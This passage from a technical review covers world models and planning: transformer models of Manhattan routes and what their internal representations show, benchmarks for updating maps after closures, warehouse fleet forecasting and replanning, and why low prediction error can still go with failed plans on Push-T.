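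Longer training may not explain the ordinary transformer's rise from 74% in the original experiment to 85%, because Teoh and colleagues also used a narrower model, with 88 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion, and limited the test to destinations within 50 steps, half the original limit.

NextLat's advantage also depends on the type of detour. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) ran the test with adversarial detours at 75% on the ordinary transformer and the NextLat model that Teoh and colleagues had released. The ordinary transformer had a success rate of 77.5%, and NextLat had 78.5%.

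### Looking for the map inside the model

Beckmann and colleagues mainly study the original random-walk model. They accept that it fails on some routes but dispute that an incoherent map is the cause. To test this, they examined the model's internal activity instead of drawing conclusions from its routes.

The model has 48 layers, and each outputs a vector of 1,600 numbers for every symbol. For each intersection, the researchers averaged the vectors from rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all intersections. The result is a direction that represents the intersection. To locate the car on a new ride, they found the intersection whose direction best matched the current vector. At layer 18, this method was correct on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of intersections.

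A model may contain information that it doesn't use, so Beckmann and colleagues also tried to change the car's apparent position. They picked two intersections that were each one move away from the same destination but required different moves to get there. With the car at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the vector and added the second intersection's direction. In 93% of 200 scenes, the model chose the move that was right for the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when they used a random intersection's direction.

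This shows that the model uses its representation of the intersections, but a street map also has to record where each street leads. The researchers tested this in two ways:

- They inserted an intersection's direction, gave the model a turn and checked which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%.
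- They trained simple linear readouts to predict the next intersection from the model's vectors during ordinary rides. At intersections held out from this training, the readouts were right for 89.2% of legal moves.

The evidence for the streets is good but somewhat weaker than the evidence for the intersections. The insertion test also has problems. When Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller model through training, its top-five score on this test fell from 59% to 32% in the later stages, while the readouts kept improving. They suspect the test's artificial set-up suits the model less well as training changes how it uses past positions.

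### How overlapping intersections cause wrong turns

If the map is largely correct, the illegal turns must have another cause, which Beckmann and colleagues attribute mainly to how the model stores intersections. More than 4,500 directions have to share a small part of the 1,600-dimensional space, so they overlap, which is called superposition. On average, an intersection's direction has a similarity of 0.67 to its closest neighbour's, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

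Suppose the signal for the car's true intersection has a strength of 400. The closest neighbour then registers 268, so the true intersection leads by 132. If the signal weakens to 200, the neighbour registers 134 and the lead shrinks to 66. The same amount of noise is then much more likely to make the wrong intersection's signal the strongest, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but illegal at the car's real position.

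Many of these errors do no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so a turn that suits the mistaken intersection often suits the real one too. The model also uses its record of recent positions, which can correct the error a few moves later. Serious errors occur when the signal becomes so weak that the model mistakes the real intersection for one with different exits.

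The signal is weakest late in a long ride when the car is still far from its destination. This rarely happens in random walks, which double back so much that start and destination are typically only nine moves apart. It happens often with adversarial detours, which drive the car away from its goal. States with at least 40 moves behind the car and at least 20 still to go made up 32.3% of the detour test, compared with 0.4% of ordinary rides. Beckmann and colleagues found no distinct drop in the signal after individual forced turns. This model has trouble as detours accumulate, whereas the shortest-path model usually failed after one.

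This could also explain the map that Vafa and colleagues drew. Their comparison map contained errors inserted at random, but localisation errors cluster in long rides, and the wrong turns often fit some other intersection. A model with a good map but poor localisation could therefore produce a stranger drawing than random errors would.

### Correcting the position signal

Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation by editing the vectors just before an illegal turn. Either removing the noise or restoring the signal for the true intersection made illegal turns less likely in every category of failure. In the detour test, random edits of the same size reduced the probability of an illegal turn by at most 9%.

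In a second experiment, they added the direction of the true intersection after every turn:

| Test of the random-walk model | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Routes without an illegal turn, no detours | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful routes, 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 52.4% | 69.1% |

(Vafa and colleagues had measured 51% for the same model under adversarial detours, with a standard error of 5 points.)

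The correction serves much the same purpose as oracle dynamics for a planner. Without detours, it eliminated about two thirds of the routes with illegal turns. In the detour test, it cut the failure rate from 36.9% to 28.1%, so about three quarters of the failures remained. A stronger correction might remove more of them. Some failures also don't involve illegal turns. In a larger run of 10,000 rides, 10.7% ended at the wrong place. Localisation errors are clearly one cause of the detour failures, but the experiment doesn't establish that they are the main one.

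The compression test is harder to interpret than it first seemed. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed. In all 146, the model's vectors correctly identified the shared intersection after both routes, and the errors came later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the same routes but moved the destination from 1–4 moves away to more than 60, the score fell from 98% to 17%.

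The strict scoring rule contributes to low compression scores. With 30 continuations of about 85 turns each, a pair must pass about 2,550 checks. If only one turn in 2,550 fell below the threshold, and such misses were independent, about 63% of pairs would fail. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model represents two routes as leading to different places.

### What a failed route says about the map

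Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Vafa and colleagues consider a map recovered if the model's output allows all legal continuations of a route and no others. None of the models meets this standard, and what Beckmann and colleagues found inside the random-walk model doesn't change that. But their findings do challenge the claim that this model fails at detours because its map is incoherent.

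The original diagnosis holds up better for the models trained on shortest paths, where poor behaviour and a poor internal map do go together. The method that located 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk model located only 12.7% in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in its noisy counterpart. Under 75% adversarial detours, these two models had success rates of 0.0% and 0.2%.

Even these internal measurements depend on the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained readout identified the car's position 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaged directions. But the readout's directions successfully moved the car's apparent position 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the averaged directions. The model evidently contains more information about position than the averaging method finds, though it may not use all of it when choosing a turn.

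Success rates can't rank the internal maps of different models either. Under adversarial detours, the smaller random-walk model from Teoh and colleagues succeeded 77.5% of the time, against 63.1% for the original, because it lost track of the car less often. Yet the car's position was about equally easy to read in both models.

A model can also have an accurate map of the streets and still miss its destination, so a low arrival rate may not mean the map is wrong. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate signal in the original model for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, more than 99% of the turns remained legal, but the share of rides that reached the most distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%.

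The right fix depends on why the model fails. If it has learned the wrong streets, it needs training routes that cover them better. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that long rides far from the destination would be more useful if the model has learned the streets correctly but loses track of the car's position. In a real car, a satellite positioning signal could supply that position directly, if the model had learned to use it.

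## Blocked passages: test mazes and warehouse fleets

The Manhattan detours pushed a car off its route but left every street open. When a passage closes, the agent's map is also out of date. To reach its goal, the agent has to remember the rest of the map, correct the part that changed and plan a route on the corrected map. Tests often run an agent only in the environment it has already explored. Sinha argues that existing tests can fail to distinguish between these three abilities.

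### Three failures on a six-node map

Take a small map with six places and six passages:

```
A — B — C
|       |
D — E — F
```

A robot has explored every passage and now has to get from A to C. The short route through B takes two moves, and the long route through D, E and F takes four. Someone then closes the passage between B and C, and the robot can see the closure only from B. A robot with all three abilities drives to B, finds the passage closed, returns to A and takes the long route, reaching C after six moves in total.

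Each ability can fail separately:

- **Memory.** The robot has lost the passage E–F from its map. At B it correctly deletes B–C, finds no route left and gives up. Nobody would have noticed the gap before the closure, because the short route doesn't use E–F.
- **Updating.** The robot remembers all six passages but doesn't record the closure. Every new plan begins with the move from B to C, so it stays at B until time runs out. In another version of this failure, it deletes B–C while the closure is in view and restores it after returning to A, so it shuttles between A and B.
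- **Planning.** The robot's map is correct, but its planner searches only four moves ahead. The detour takes five moves from B, so the planner doesn't find it.

The same planner would have succeeded if the robot had been at A when it learned of the closure, because the detour from there takes only four moves. Whether a planner is good enough can therefore depend on how early the map is corrected.

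All three robots have a success rate of zero, so a tester needs other evidence to tell them apart. The tester can check the stored map for E–F to test memory, and for B–C after the visit to B to test updating. To test planning alone, the tester can give the planner a correct map. These checks are easy with an explicit map. If the map exists only in a latent state, the tester needs a trained readout or questions the model can answer.

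### MapShift: explore, change, test again

MapShift, Sinha's benchmark, builds this separation into its protocol. An agent first explores a base environment without a reward for any particular task, because an agent trained only to reach C might never learn the long route. The benchmark then makes one controlled change, either to distances, the connections between places, the effects of actions or the meaning of things in the environment. Finally, the agent has to plan, answer questions and adapt in the changed environment.

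Each changed environment is paired with an unchanged version, and the changes are graded by severity. The software also checks that the tests are valid. For the expanded release, which has 24 environment patterns, Sinha reports no fatal information leaks and no rejected tasks. A reference solver could complete every task, so no goal was impossible, and all changes passed the checks on their type and size.

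The main result concerns the "belief-update advantage", the lead of an agent that revises its map over one that doesn't. The advantage was 0.102 in the unchanged environment, 0.304 after a change to the connections, and 0.724 after a change of meaning. Testing only in the unchanged environment would therefore understate the value of updating by a factor of about three for connections and seven for meaning.

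These figures come from a deterministic diagnostic. They are evidence that the protocol can expose a difference that ordinary testing largely misses, but they don't estimate how much a trained neural network would gain from updating its map.

Sinha also found that the ranking of some planning results depended on the protocol. The six-node map shows how this can happen. A planner with a perfect but fixed map reaches the goal in two moves before the closure but never reaches it afterward. A planner that always takes the long route needs four moves in both cases, so it ranks second before the closure and first after it.

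*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) uses a different kind of layout test. It trains a model only on default arenas, then tests it on seven altered ones, including stretched, rotated and mirrored versions of an arena with two doors. Most change only the geometry and keep the same agents, physics and task, so a model that has memorised the training layout should fail. This tests whether knowledge of movement transfers to a new place, not whether an agent can correct its map of a place it has explored.

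### Four levels of information about a closed gate

Sun (2026), in *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models*, studies the updating step in a simulated maze of concentric rings. A ball rolls through gates in the ring walls as the maze tilts. The program keeps its own record of which gates are open, so closing a gate in the maze doesn't automatically change the map used for planning. Sun compares four conditions:

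| Condition | When the program learns that a gate has closed | What happens when a gate on its route closes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Never | It keeps steering toward the closed gate and fails |
| Local | When the gate comes within its observation radius | It recovers after a delay |
| Oracle | Immediately | It abandons the route almost at once |
| Continual memory | As in the local condition, but it can also predict gates from earlier episodes | It can change route before the gate comes into view |

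(Unlike oracle dynamics, this oracle supplies only the true state of the gates.)

When the maze did not change, the frozen, local and oracle conditions performed about equally well. They also use the same route controller, so their different results after a closure come from what they know about the gates. Sun describes these results without giving success rates. In the local condition, the delay was shorter with a larger observation radius and longer when the changed gate was farther away (a rank correlation of 0.81).

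The local condition has another weakness, which is that it solves the same problem from scratch every time. After nine closures of the same kind, it needs just as long to notice the tenth. The continual-memory condition is meant to learn from such repetitions. Each ring has a state C with two possible values that affects the route, and neighbouring rings usually agree:

$$P(C_{k-1} = C_k) = 1 - \varepsilon$$

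Here k numbers the rings, and ε is the probability that two neighbouring rings differ. The program takes the state of one ring and predicts the state of the next from a running count of past agreements and disagreements. Suppose the count starts with one imaginary case of each, a common choice, and the program then records nine agreements and one disagreement. It estimates the probability that the next pair agrees as (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 83%.

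With ε set to 0.1, no predictor can be right more than 90% of the time. The memory's accuracy rose from 56.4% without usable history to 89.8% after 64 episodes, and route corrections fell from 1.74 to 0.41 per episode. It pools its counts across all rings, so it also reached 89.8% on a pair of rings that Sun had left out of training. Memories that stored whole episodes or kept a separate count for each position stayed near 57% on that pair.

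Sun's most useful control set ε to 0.5, so that one ring gave no information about the next. Accuracy stayed at about 50% however many episodes the program had seen. Without this control, a tester might conclude that a memory is generally adaptable when it has only learned a pattern built into the benchmark.

The six-node map shows what such a prediction is worth. Suppose the robot is at A and believes that B–C is closed with probability p. The long route takes four moves in either case. Trying the short route first takes two moves if the passage is open and six if it is closed, which on average is

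$$2(1 - p) + 6p = 2 + 4p$$

The long route is better when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.9, it saves 1.6 moves on average, although the robot makes an unnecessary detour one time in ten. At p = 0.5, both routes take four moves on average, so the prediction doesn't help the robot choose.

Sun then tested whether better predictions changed the ball's path. In 15 episodes, a change made the current route invalid. The local controller kept pursuing the obsolete target for 7.8 seconds on average, while the memory-based controller dropped it after one simulation step (0.008 seconds). Mean completion time fell from 42.3 to 34.7 seconds. In another 15 episodes, a gate changed but the current route remained correct. The two controllers finished these at exactly the same time, so the memory evidently didn't cause needless rerouting. But the memory never made a wrong prediction that altered the route in any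 of the 30 episodes, so they don't measure the effect of such a mistake.

With a rolling ball, unlike on the six-node map, a correct route can still fail if the ball responds to the tilt differently from the prediction. Sun's program fits five physical quantities, such as drag and the lag of the tilting mechanism, to recorded motion, and after 2,000 experiences the largest error was 4.7%. The program had the correct equations from the start and only had to estimate these quantities. It also recognised every visible gate without error. Learning the same things from camera images would be considerably harder.

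### A new wall in a humanoid's maze

*Topological Necessities* (Shi and Li, 2026) reports success rates for a blocked corridor. Its system uses recordings of successful runs to plan routes for a simulated humanoid robot. It searches the recordings for narrow places that every run along a given route has to cross, and uses these places to guide the robot through a series of waypoints. Unlike a world model, the system doesn't predict the result of each action, but its stored routes can go out of date just as a world model can.

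The researchers added a solid wall across one corridor and ran 150 episodes with the old routes. They then deleted the recorded runs that the wall would have blocked, which left 116 of 232, and computed the routes again:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No wall | 96.7% |
| Wall, old routes | 7.3% |
| Wall, recomputed routes | 92.0% |

With the old routes, 93% of episodes timed out, which accounts for nearly all the failures. The waypoints led the robot into the corridor, where it hit the wall. It then couldn't leave because a rule let it switch routes only within 1.5 distance units of the other route, and the wall was further away than that.

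The robot therefore had a usable alternative among its stored routes but couldn't switch to it. The system failed to update its map, and the commitment rule made the consequences worse, as Shi and Li acknowledge. Such rules exist because a robot that can always switch may waver between two routes. Since the rule contributed to the result, the 7.3% can't be taken as the typical effect of an outdated map, especially as the test used only one wall and one task.

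The 92.0% also depends on the researchers using the wall's known position to decide which recordings to delete, so the robot didn't have to discover the closure itself. This makes the result closer to Sun's oracle condition than to the local one. In another control, Shi and Li placed an obstacle where no recorded run had gone, and all 18 narrow places stayed the same. They use this to show that the routes depend only on the recordings. That dependence is a limitation for a robot facing a new wall, because its routes stay the same until someone updates the data.

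### DeepFleet: four ways to forecast a warehouse floor

A warehouse aisle can be open on the map but blocked by another robot that has stopped in it. *DeepFleet* (2025) presents a set of learned models from Amazon Robotics that forecast the movements of whole fleets. The models represent a warehouse as a graph of locations and the permitted moves between them. Each robot's state includes its position, heading, goal and load, and it can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait.

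Amazon Robotics built four designs:

| Design | Input | Prediction | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | A robot's last five states and actions, its 30 nearest robots and the nearest floor markers and objects | That robot's next action | 97 million | About 5 million robot-hours |
| Robot-floor | A robot's last ten states and actions and a snapshot of the whole floor | That robot's next action | 840 million | About 700,000 robot-hours |
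| Image-floor | The last 60 seconds of the floor, drawn as a grid with one cell per location | The next state of the whole grid | 900 million | About 3 million robot-hours |
| Graph-floor | The last 4 seconds of the floor, as a graph of locations and connections | Actions and states of all robots | 13 million | About 2 million robot-hours |

To make a forecast, the robot-centric model predicts an action for every robot, and a hand-written program then tries to carry out those actions. Each robot reserves the locations it needs, or waits if another robot has already reserved one of them. The next step of the rollout starts from the resulting positions.

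Unlike the doorway robot's world model, DeepFleet's models mostly predict which actions the robots will take, based on records of how Amazon's existing control software moved them. They can forecast traffic under the usual rules, but the records don't directly support forecasts under new rules.

The developers tested the models on records from seven warehouse floors over seven days, which they had kept out of training. They extended each forecast to 60 seconds and compared it with what the robots had really done:

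| Design | Position error (metres) | Error in loading times | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 8.7 | 14.9 | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 16.1 | 6.5 | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 25.0 | 48.3 | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 10.8 | 21.4 | 14.2% |

The congestion error is the relative error in a model's forecast of the share of travel time that robots lose because others are in the way. If a trip takes 100 seconds and would take 80 on an empty floor, the share is 20%. A forecast of 21% would then have an error of 5%, and a forecast of about 57%, nearly three times the true value, would have an error of 186.6%.

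The robot-centric model had the lowest position and congestion errors. The graph-floor model came second on position with by far the fewest parameters. The image-floor model did worst, and in its forecasts robots sometimes jumped across the floor from one second to the next. Amazon Robotics suspects that an image with one pixel per robot is poorly suited to modelling interactions between neighbouring robots. The models also differ in size and training data, so the ranking can't be attributed to design alone.

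The position error can stay low even when the model fails to predict that a robot will stall. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the timing of two tracks until they match as closely as possible, then averages the distance between them. If a robot stood still for ten seconds while the model forecast that it would drive straight on, the two tracks could still match almost perfectly, provided they cover the same path. The other two scores are more sensitive to this mistake, but they average over many robots.

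### A missing test: the blocked aisle

*DeepFleet* includes no test that deliberately blocks an aisle or stops a robot. It mentions that the graph-floor model can represent blocked connections and that the robot-floor model could take no-go zones as an extra input. Being able to represent this information doesn't show that a model uses it well. The training records probably contain some breakdowns, but the published scores don't separate them from normal traffic.

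No one appears to have published a test of this kind for other learned fleet models either, although a company may have run one internally. The test would be demanding because the learned part has to predict how the robots respond to a blockage. In the robot-centric design, the reservation program would correctly make any robot behind a stalled one wait, but the learned part would still have to predict that the stalled robot stays where it is and that the others turn into a different aisle. If it predicted that the stalled robot would soon drive on, the forecast would show the queue clearing while the real queue was still growing.

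Amazon announced that DeepFleet would improve its robots' travel time by 10%, in a network of more than 300 facilities. The technical paper evaluates forecasts but doesn't test the 10% figure, and it describes routing and rescheduling as future applications.

The closest experiment to a blocked aisle is a traffic jam in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026), which uses a learned policy to decide which robots plan their paths first. With random priorities, the simulated warehouse was severely congested by step 100. When the learned policy took over at step 30, it cleared the jam by step 100. It gave priority to robots deep inside the jam, so a robot near the end of a narrow aisle backed out to let them through. All the robots could move, though, so the policy didn't have to handle a breakdown. The policy also isn't a world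 model, because it chooses priorities and doesn't predict future states.

### How one stopped robot delays the others

Warehouse operators can't wait for learned models to pass such a test, and other software already deals with stalled robots. These plan-execution systems mostly rely on explicit maps, fixed rules and estimates of how long each action takes, rather than learned world models.

Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues (2025), in *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding*, use an action dependency graph, which records what has to finish before each action can start. A robot's move depends on its own previous move. If two robots use the same location, the second one's move into it also depends on the first one's move out of it. Expected times follow from two simple rules:

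$$start(a) = \text{latest finish among the actions that } a \text{ depends on}$$

$$finish(a) = start(a) + duration(a)$$

Suppose three robots share two crossings, X and Y, and every move takes one second. Robot 1 drives through X to its goal. Robot 2 follows it through X, then drives through Y to its goal. Robot 3 comes from further away and crosses Y last. Just after robot 1 enters X, a person steps in front of it, and the robot stands still for seven seconds.

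| Event | Planned time | Time after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 has left X and is at its goal | 2 s | 9 s |
| Robot 2 starts to enter X | 2 s | 9 s |
| Robot 2 has left Y and is at its goal | 5 s | 12 s |
| Robot 3 starts to enter Y | 7 s | 12 s |
| Robot 3 is at its goal | 9 s | 14 s |

Robot 2 was going to enter X as soon as X was free, so it loses the full seven seconds. Robot 3 had two seconds to spare, so it loses five. The seven-second stop delays the fleet by 19 seconds in total, and robot 3 is held up even though it never comes near the person or robot 1.

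No robots collide, because each one waits for its turn. The dependency graph guarantees this for any finite delay, as long as the original plan had no conflicts. But if robot 1 never moves again, robots 2 and 3 will wait forever.

The fleet can recover some of the lost time by changing the order at Y. Robot 3 can cross first, from second 7 to second 9, because robot 2 won't get there until second 10. This removes robot 3's delay without delaying robot 2 further, and the total falls from 19 to 14 seconds. Changing the order at X wouldn't help, since robot 1 is standing in it. Robot 2 needs a new path around X, if there is one.

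Searching for new paths takes computing time, so the system needs a rule for when to search. Zahrádka and colleagues calculate how much longer each robot will wait for others than originally planned. When any robot's extra wait exceeds two seconds, the system computes a new plan. In the example, robot 2's extra wait reaches seven seconds.

The system was tested in 1,300 simulated experiments on four maps with 5 to 25 robots. In each experiment, an intruder blocked one robot's path for seven seconds. The system replanned in about a third of the experiments, and this removed 27% of the added delay on average. Replanning at a random moment in those same experiments removed 7%. In the remaining experiments, replanning made little difference, so the system was mostly right to keep the original plan.

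New plans typically took 80 milliseconds to compute, but rare cases took up to 90 seconds, during which a fleet might stand still. In a few runs, the new plan made matters worse because it left another robot waiting for one that the intruder was still blocking. The planner had no information about when the intruder would leave, so a learned model that could accurately forecast how long an obstruction will last might help.

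### Detour, drive in or stop everything

An obstruction may also last for hours, for instance after a spill or a serious malfunction. Many fleets respond with an emergency stop for every robot. In *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026) compare this with closing only the affected area, which they call a dead zone. Their robots also follow rules and explicit plans, without a learned model.

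In one response, robots already heading for the zone drive in and stop there, while new trips go around it. In another, these robots make a detour along the zone's edge, always counterclockwise. Detours change the robots' timing, so two robots that would have missed each other might now collide. Ogorelysheva and colleagues prove that this can't happen under their assumptions if robots always keep a distance of at least

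$$d = 2L + 1$$

cells, where L is the number of cells around the edge of the zone. A one-cell zone has eight cells around it, so the safe distance is 17 cells. The researchers also tried shorter distances without such a proof. The table gives approximate results for up to 15 robots and a one-cell zone on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, over 1,000 time steps:

| Response | Minimum distance between robots | Jobs finished |
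|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | No extra spacing | 50 |
| Drive in and stop | No extra spacing | 210 |
| Detour, proven safe | 17 cells | 74 |
| Detour, shorter distance | 9 cells | 120 |
| Detour, shortest distance | 4 cells | 160 |

Fleets finished the most jobs when robots were allowed to drive into the closed area, but they usually lost one or two robots. Fleets that used detours lost at most the robot already inside the area. They finished fewer jobs mainly because of the spacing rule, which applies from the start because nobody knows when or where a fault will occur. With the proven distance, only five or six robots could be on the floor at once.

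The detours with 9 cells between robots caused no collisions, and those with 4 cells caused collisions in 3% of runs with 25 robots. For an operator, the choice of spacing depends on how often areas have to close and how much a lost robot costs. Ogorelysheva and colleagues also assume that robots respond to the announcement without delay. In a real warehouse, a robot one cell away from the zone may enter it before the message arrives.

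## Low prediction error, failed plans: Push-T and Acrobot

A DeepFleet forecast can have a low position error and still miss a stalled robot, because the error measure averages over whole tracks. Averages can mislead in the same way when a planner uses a world model to choose actions. Experiments with Push-T, a simulated block-pushing task, and Acrobot, a two-part pendulum, show that prediction error can be only weakly related to planning success.

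### How a more accurate model can plan worse

Suppose testers compare two models of the doorway robot on 10,000 recorded steps. In 20 of those steps, the robot pushes against a shut door. Model A is off by 1 cm on ordinary steps, but at the shut door it predicts that the robot moves 25 cm through it. Model B is off by 2 cm on every step. Model A's mean squared error is

$$\frac{9{,}980 \times 1^2 + 20 \times 25^2}{10{,}000} \approx 2.2 \text{ cm}^2$$

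Model B's error is 4 cm². Model A's is lower, but only model B can get the robot to the charger when the left door is shut.

CEM then magnifies model A's mistake, so an error in 0.2% of the recorded steps comes to affect nearly every plan CEM evaluates. Perhaps three of the first 300 action sequences go through the shut door. Model A scores them as a shortcut, so CEM keeps them, and after several rounds most of the sequences go through the door.

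Planners can also choose actions unlike any in the training data. Yin and colleagues measured this on Push-T with two planners that held each action for five steps. With CEM, 0.7% of the resulting movements fell outside the range of the training data, compared with 35.4% for a planner that executes a single sampled plan. Holding actions raised CEM's success rate but lowered the other planner's.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to predict accurately when the robot needs good decisions. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolated this effect in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter for the task, such as the agent's position, and six don't, such as the position of a randomly moving object. The researchers made models by adding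 noise to the true dynamics and varied which numbers it affected. Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the one with noise only on irrelevant numbers succeeded 97% of the time, while the one with noise mainly on relevant numbers succeeded 37% of the time.

Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers. This difference is partly due to the experiment's design, because the planner's scoring rule ignores the six irrelevant numbers. Outside a grid world, testers rarely know in advance which parts of a latent state matter. The researchers tried to estimate this from a learned model but failed.

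### Errors that change the ranking of plans

A planner has to choose the better plan, and it can often do so with inaccurate predictions. Suppose the left door is shut. After a fixed number of steps, a plan through the left door would leave the robot 4 m from the charger, and a plan through the right door would leave it 2 m away.

| | Left-door plan | Right-door plan | Mean squared error | Planner's choice |
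|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 4 m | 2 m | | Right |
| Model C | 7 m | 5 m | 9 m² | Right |
| Model D | 2.8 m | 3.2 m | 1.44 m² | Left |

Model C adds 3 m to both distances, which doesn't affect the choice. Model D has the correct average distance but reverses the difference between the plans.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separate these two components in latent world models. For K action sequences from the same start, let e_j be the error vector for sequence j, meaning the predicted final latent state minus the encoding of what really happened. If ē is the average of the K error vectors, the mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

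$$\text{mean of } \|e_j\|^2 = \|\bar e\|^2 + \text{mean of } \|e_j - \bar e\|^2$$

The first part is the error that all the sequences share, and the second is the error in the differences between them. The researchers tested four kinds of model on four tasks, using 256 starts per task and 300 action sequences per start. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking of the plans more than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error.

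In a separate study with LeWorldModel (LeWM), however, correcting the shared error worked better on Push-T and on an arm-reaching task, so the rule isn't universal. One reason is that these planners compare squared distances in the latent space, and a shared shift can change how those distances rank. The corrections use the true outcomes, so they are useful for diagnosing a model but can't improve a robot in use.

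The prediction error of a latent world model means little in isolation, as an extreme case shows. LeWM's training includes a term that keeps the latent states of different images apart. When Min and colleagues removed it, prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but planning success fell on every task. If the encoder gives nearly the same vector for every image, the next vector is easy to predict, but the planner can no longer use its distance from the goal to choose actions.

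### The Push-T benchmark

In Push-T, a small pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a given position on a flat canvas. An episode succeeds only if the pusher and the block both end near their goal positions and the block is within 20 degrees of its goal angle. Maes and colleagues used this task to compare five methods in stable-worldmodel, all trained on the same recordings of expert behaviour. Each test takes a start image and a goal image 25 steps apart in one recording and gives the agent 50 steps to reach the goal.

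| Method | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | Learns the encoder and predictor together | 94% |
| DINO-WM | Learns a predictor for an existing image encoder | 92% |
| PLDM | Similar to LeWM, with more terms in its training objective | 78% |
| GCBC | A policy that imitates the expert, without a world model | 75% |
| TD-MPC2 | A world model that also predicts rewards and the value of states | 12% |

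TD-MPC2 normally collects new experience while it learns, and it did well on other control tasks when Maes and colleagues trained it that way. On Push-T, it had only the fixed recordings. The researchers plotted the latent states from its trajectories and found that these states soon left the region covered by the expert data. They suspect that its unusual actions cause prediction errors that the recordings cannot correct.

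### Four levels of shift, overlapping errors

The researchers then tested whether prediction error distinguishes successful plans from failed ones. They used 256 trajectories at each of four levels of distribution shift:

1. expert trajectories from the training data
2. expert trajectories held out from training
3. trajectories from a policy that acts at random
4. random-policy trajectories in which the colours, shapes, sizes, background and other properties also change

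For LeWM and PLDM, the distributions of prediction error for successful and failed trajectories largely overlapped at every level, so a low error on a given trajectory did not guarantee that planning would succeed.

Average error still rose with each level of shift in both models. A tester could therefore use it as a sign that a robot has entered unfamiliar conditions, but not to predict which of its plans will fail.

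Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, cause most planning failures. The plots don't fully support this. Prediction error averaged over a trajectory can hide an error at the moment the pusher touches the block, and it doesn't measure how well the model ranks the planner's alternatives. Prediction errors could therefore still cause many of the failures.

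### Changing one property at a time

In another experiment, the researchers changed one property of the scene at a time. The table gives the success rates for changes of colour, size and shape. The "marker" is a green T painted on the canvas.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the canvas | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
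| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the marker | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Size of the marker | 26% | 18% | 14% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

LeWM's success rate fell from 50.8% to 6% when the canvas changed colour, a retention ratio of about 12%. The baseline is 50.8% rather than the 94% from the main benchmark because every row in this table, including "None", uses starts and goals from random-policy trajectories, while the main benchmark uses expert trajectories. Switching to these unfamiliar starts and goals had already lowered LeWM's success rate by 43 points, so measuring from 94% would overstate the effect of the canvas colour.

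The number of episodes also seems to vary within the table. A rate of 50.8% matches 130 successes in 256 episodes, whereas all the other entries are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 episodes. If those entries did use 50 episodes, LeWM's 6% represents three successes, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 16%. The drop is large even at 16%. PLDM's 52% with a new pusher shape is not evidence of an improvement over 50.8%.

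DINO-WM's results are harder to interpret because its success rate is only 20% before any change. With a recoloured pusher it reaches 18%, which is probably one success fewer in 50 episodes. It keeps 90% of its original success rate, compared with 24% for LeWM, although the two models' success rates with the recoloured pusher are only six points apart. A model that starts at 20% can't lose more than 20 points, so these results don't establish that DINO-WM copes better with new colours. Repeating the changes on expert trajectories, where all three models start at 78% or higher, would give a fairer comparison.

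Yin and colleagues point out that the green T marker is part of the scene and not the goal, which the planner receives as an image. Recolouring the marker doesn't change the task, yet LeWM's success rate fell to 14%. In Wang and colleagues' grid world, errors in irrelevant details did no harm because the planner ignored those details. LeWM's planner, however, compares complete latent states, so any detail the encoder records can affect the choice of plan.

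The effect also depends on the new colour. LeWM kept a high success rate on green canvases and on those close to the original white, but did badly on most strong reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues suggest that green is easier because the marker made it familiar. A single success rate for "changed canvas colour" therefore depends on the mix of colours in the test.

### Search and scoring errors on Push-T

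An episode in this benchmark can fail because of the planner rather than the predictor. Yin and colleagues found that the usual version of CEM samples too few plans that move far in one direction. DINO-WM and similar models predict five steps at a time, and CEM draws a separate random action for each of the five, so the actions partly cancel out. The researchers instead drew one action and held it for all five steps, leaving the model and the number of rollouts unchanged.

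Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes across three tasks and three models, so at least 55% of the original failures were search errors. On Push-T alone, at least 34% were. These tests had no perturbations, but Maes and colleagues used similar CEM settings, so search errors may also have caused some of the failures in their table.

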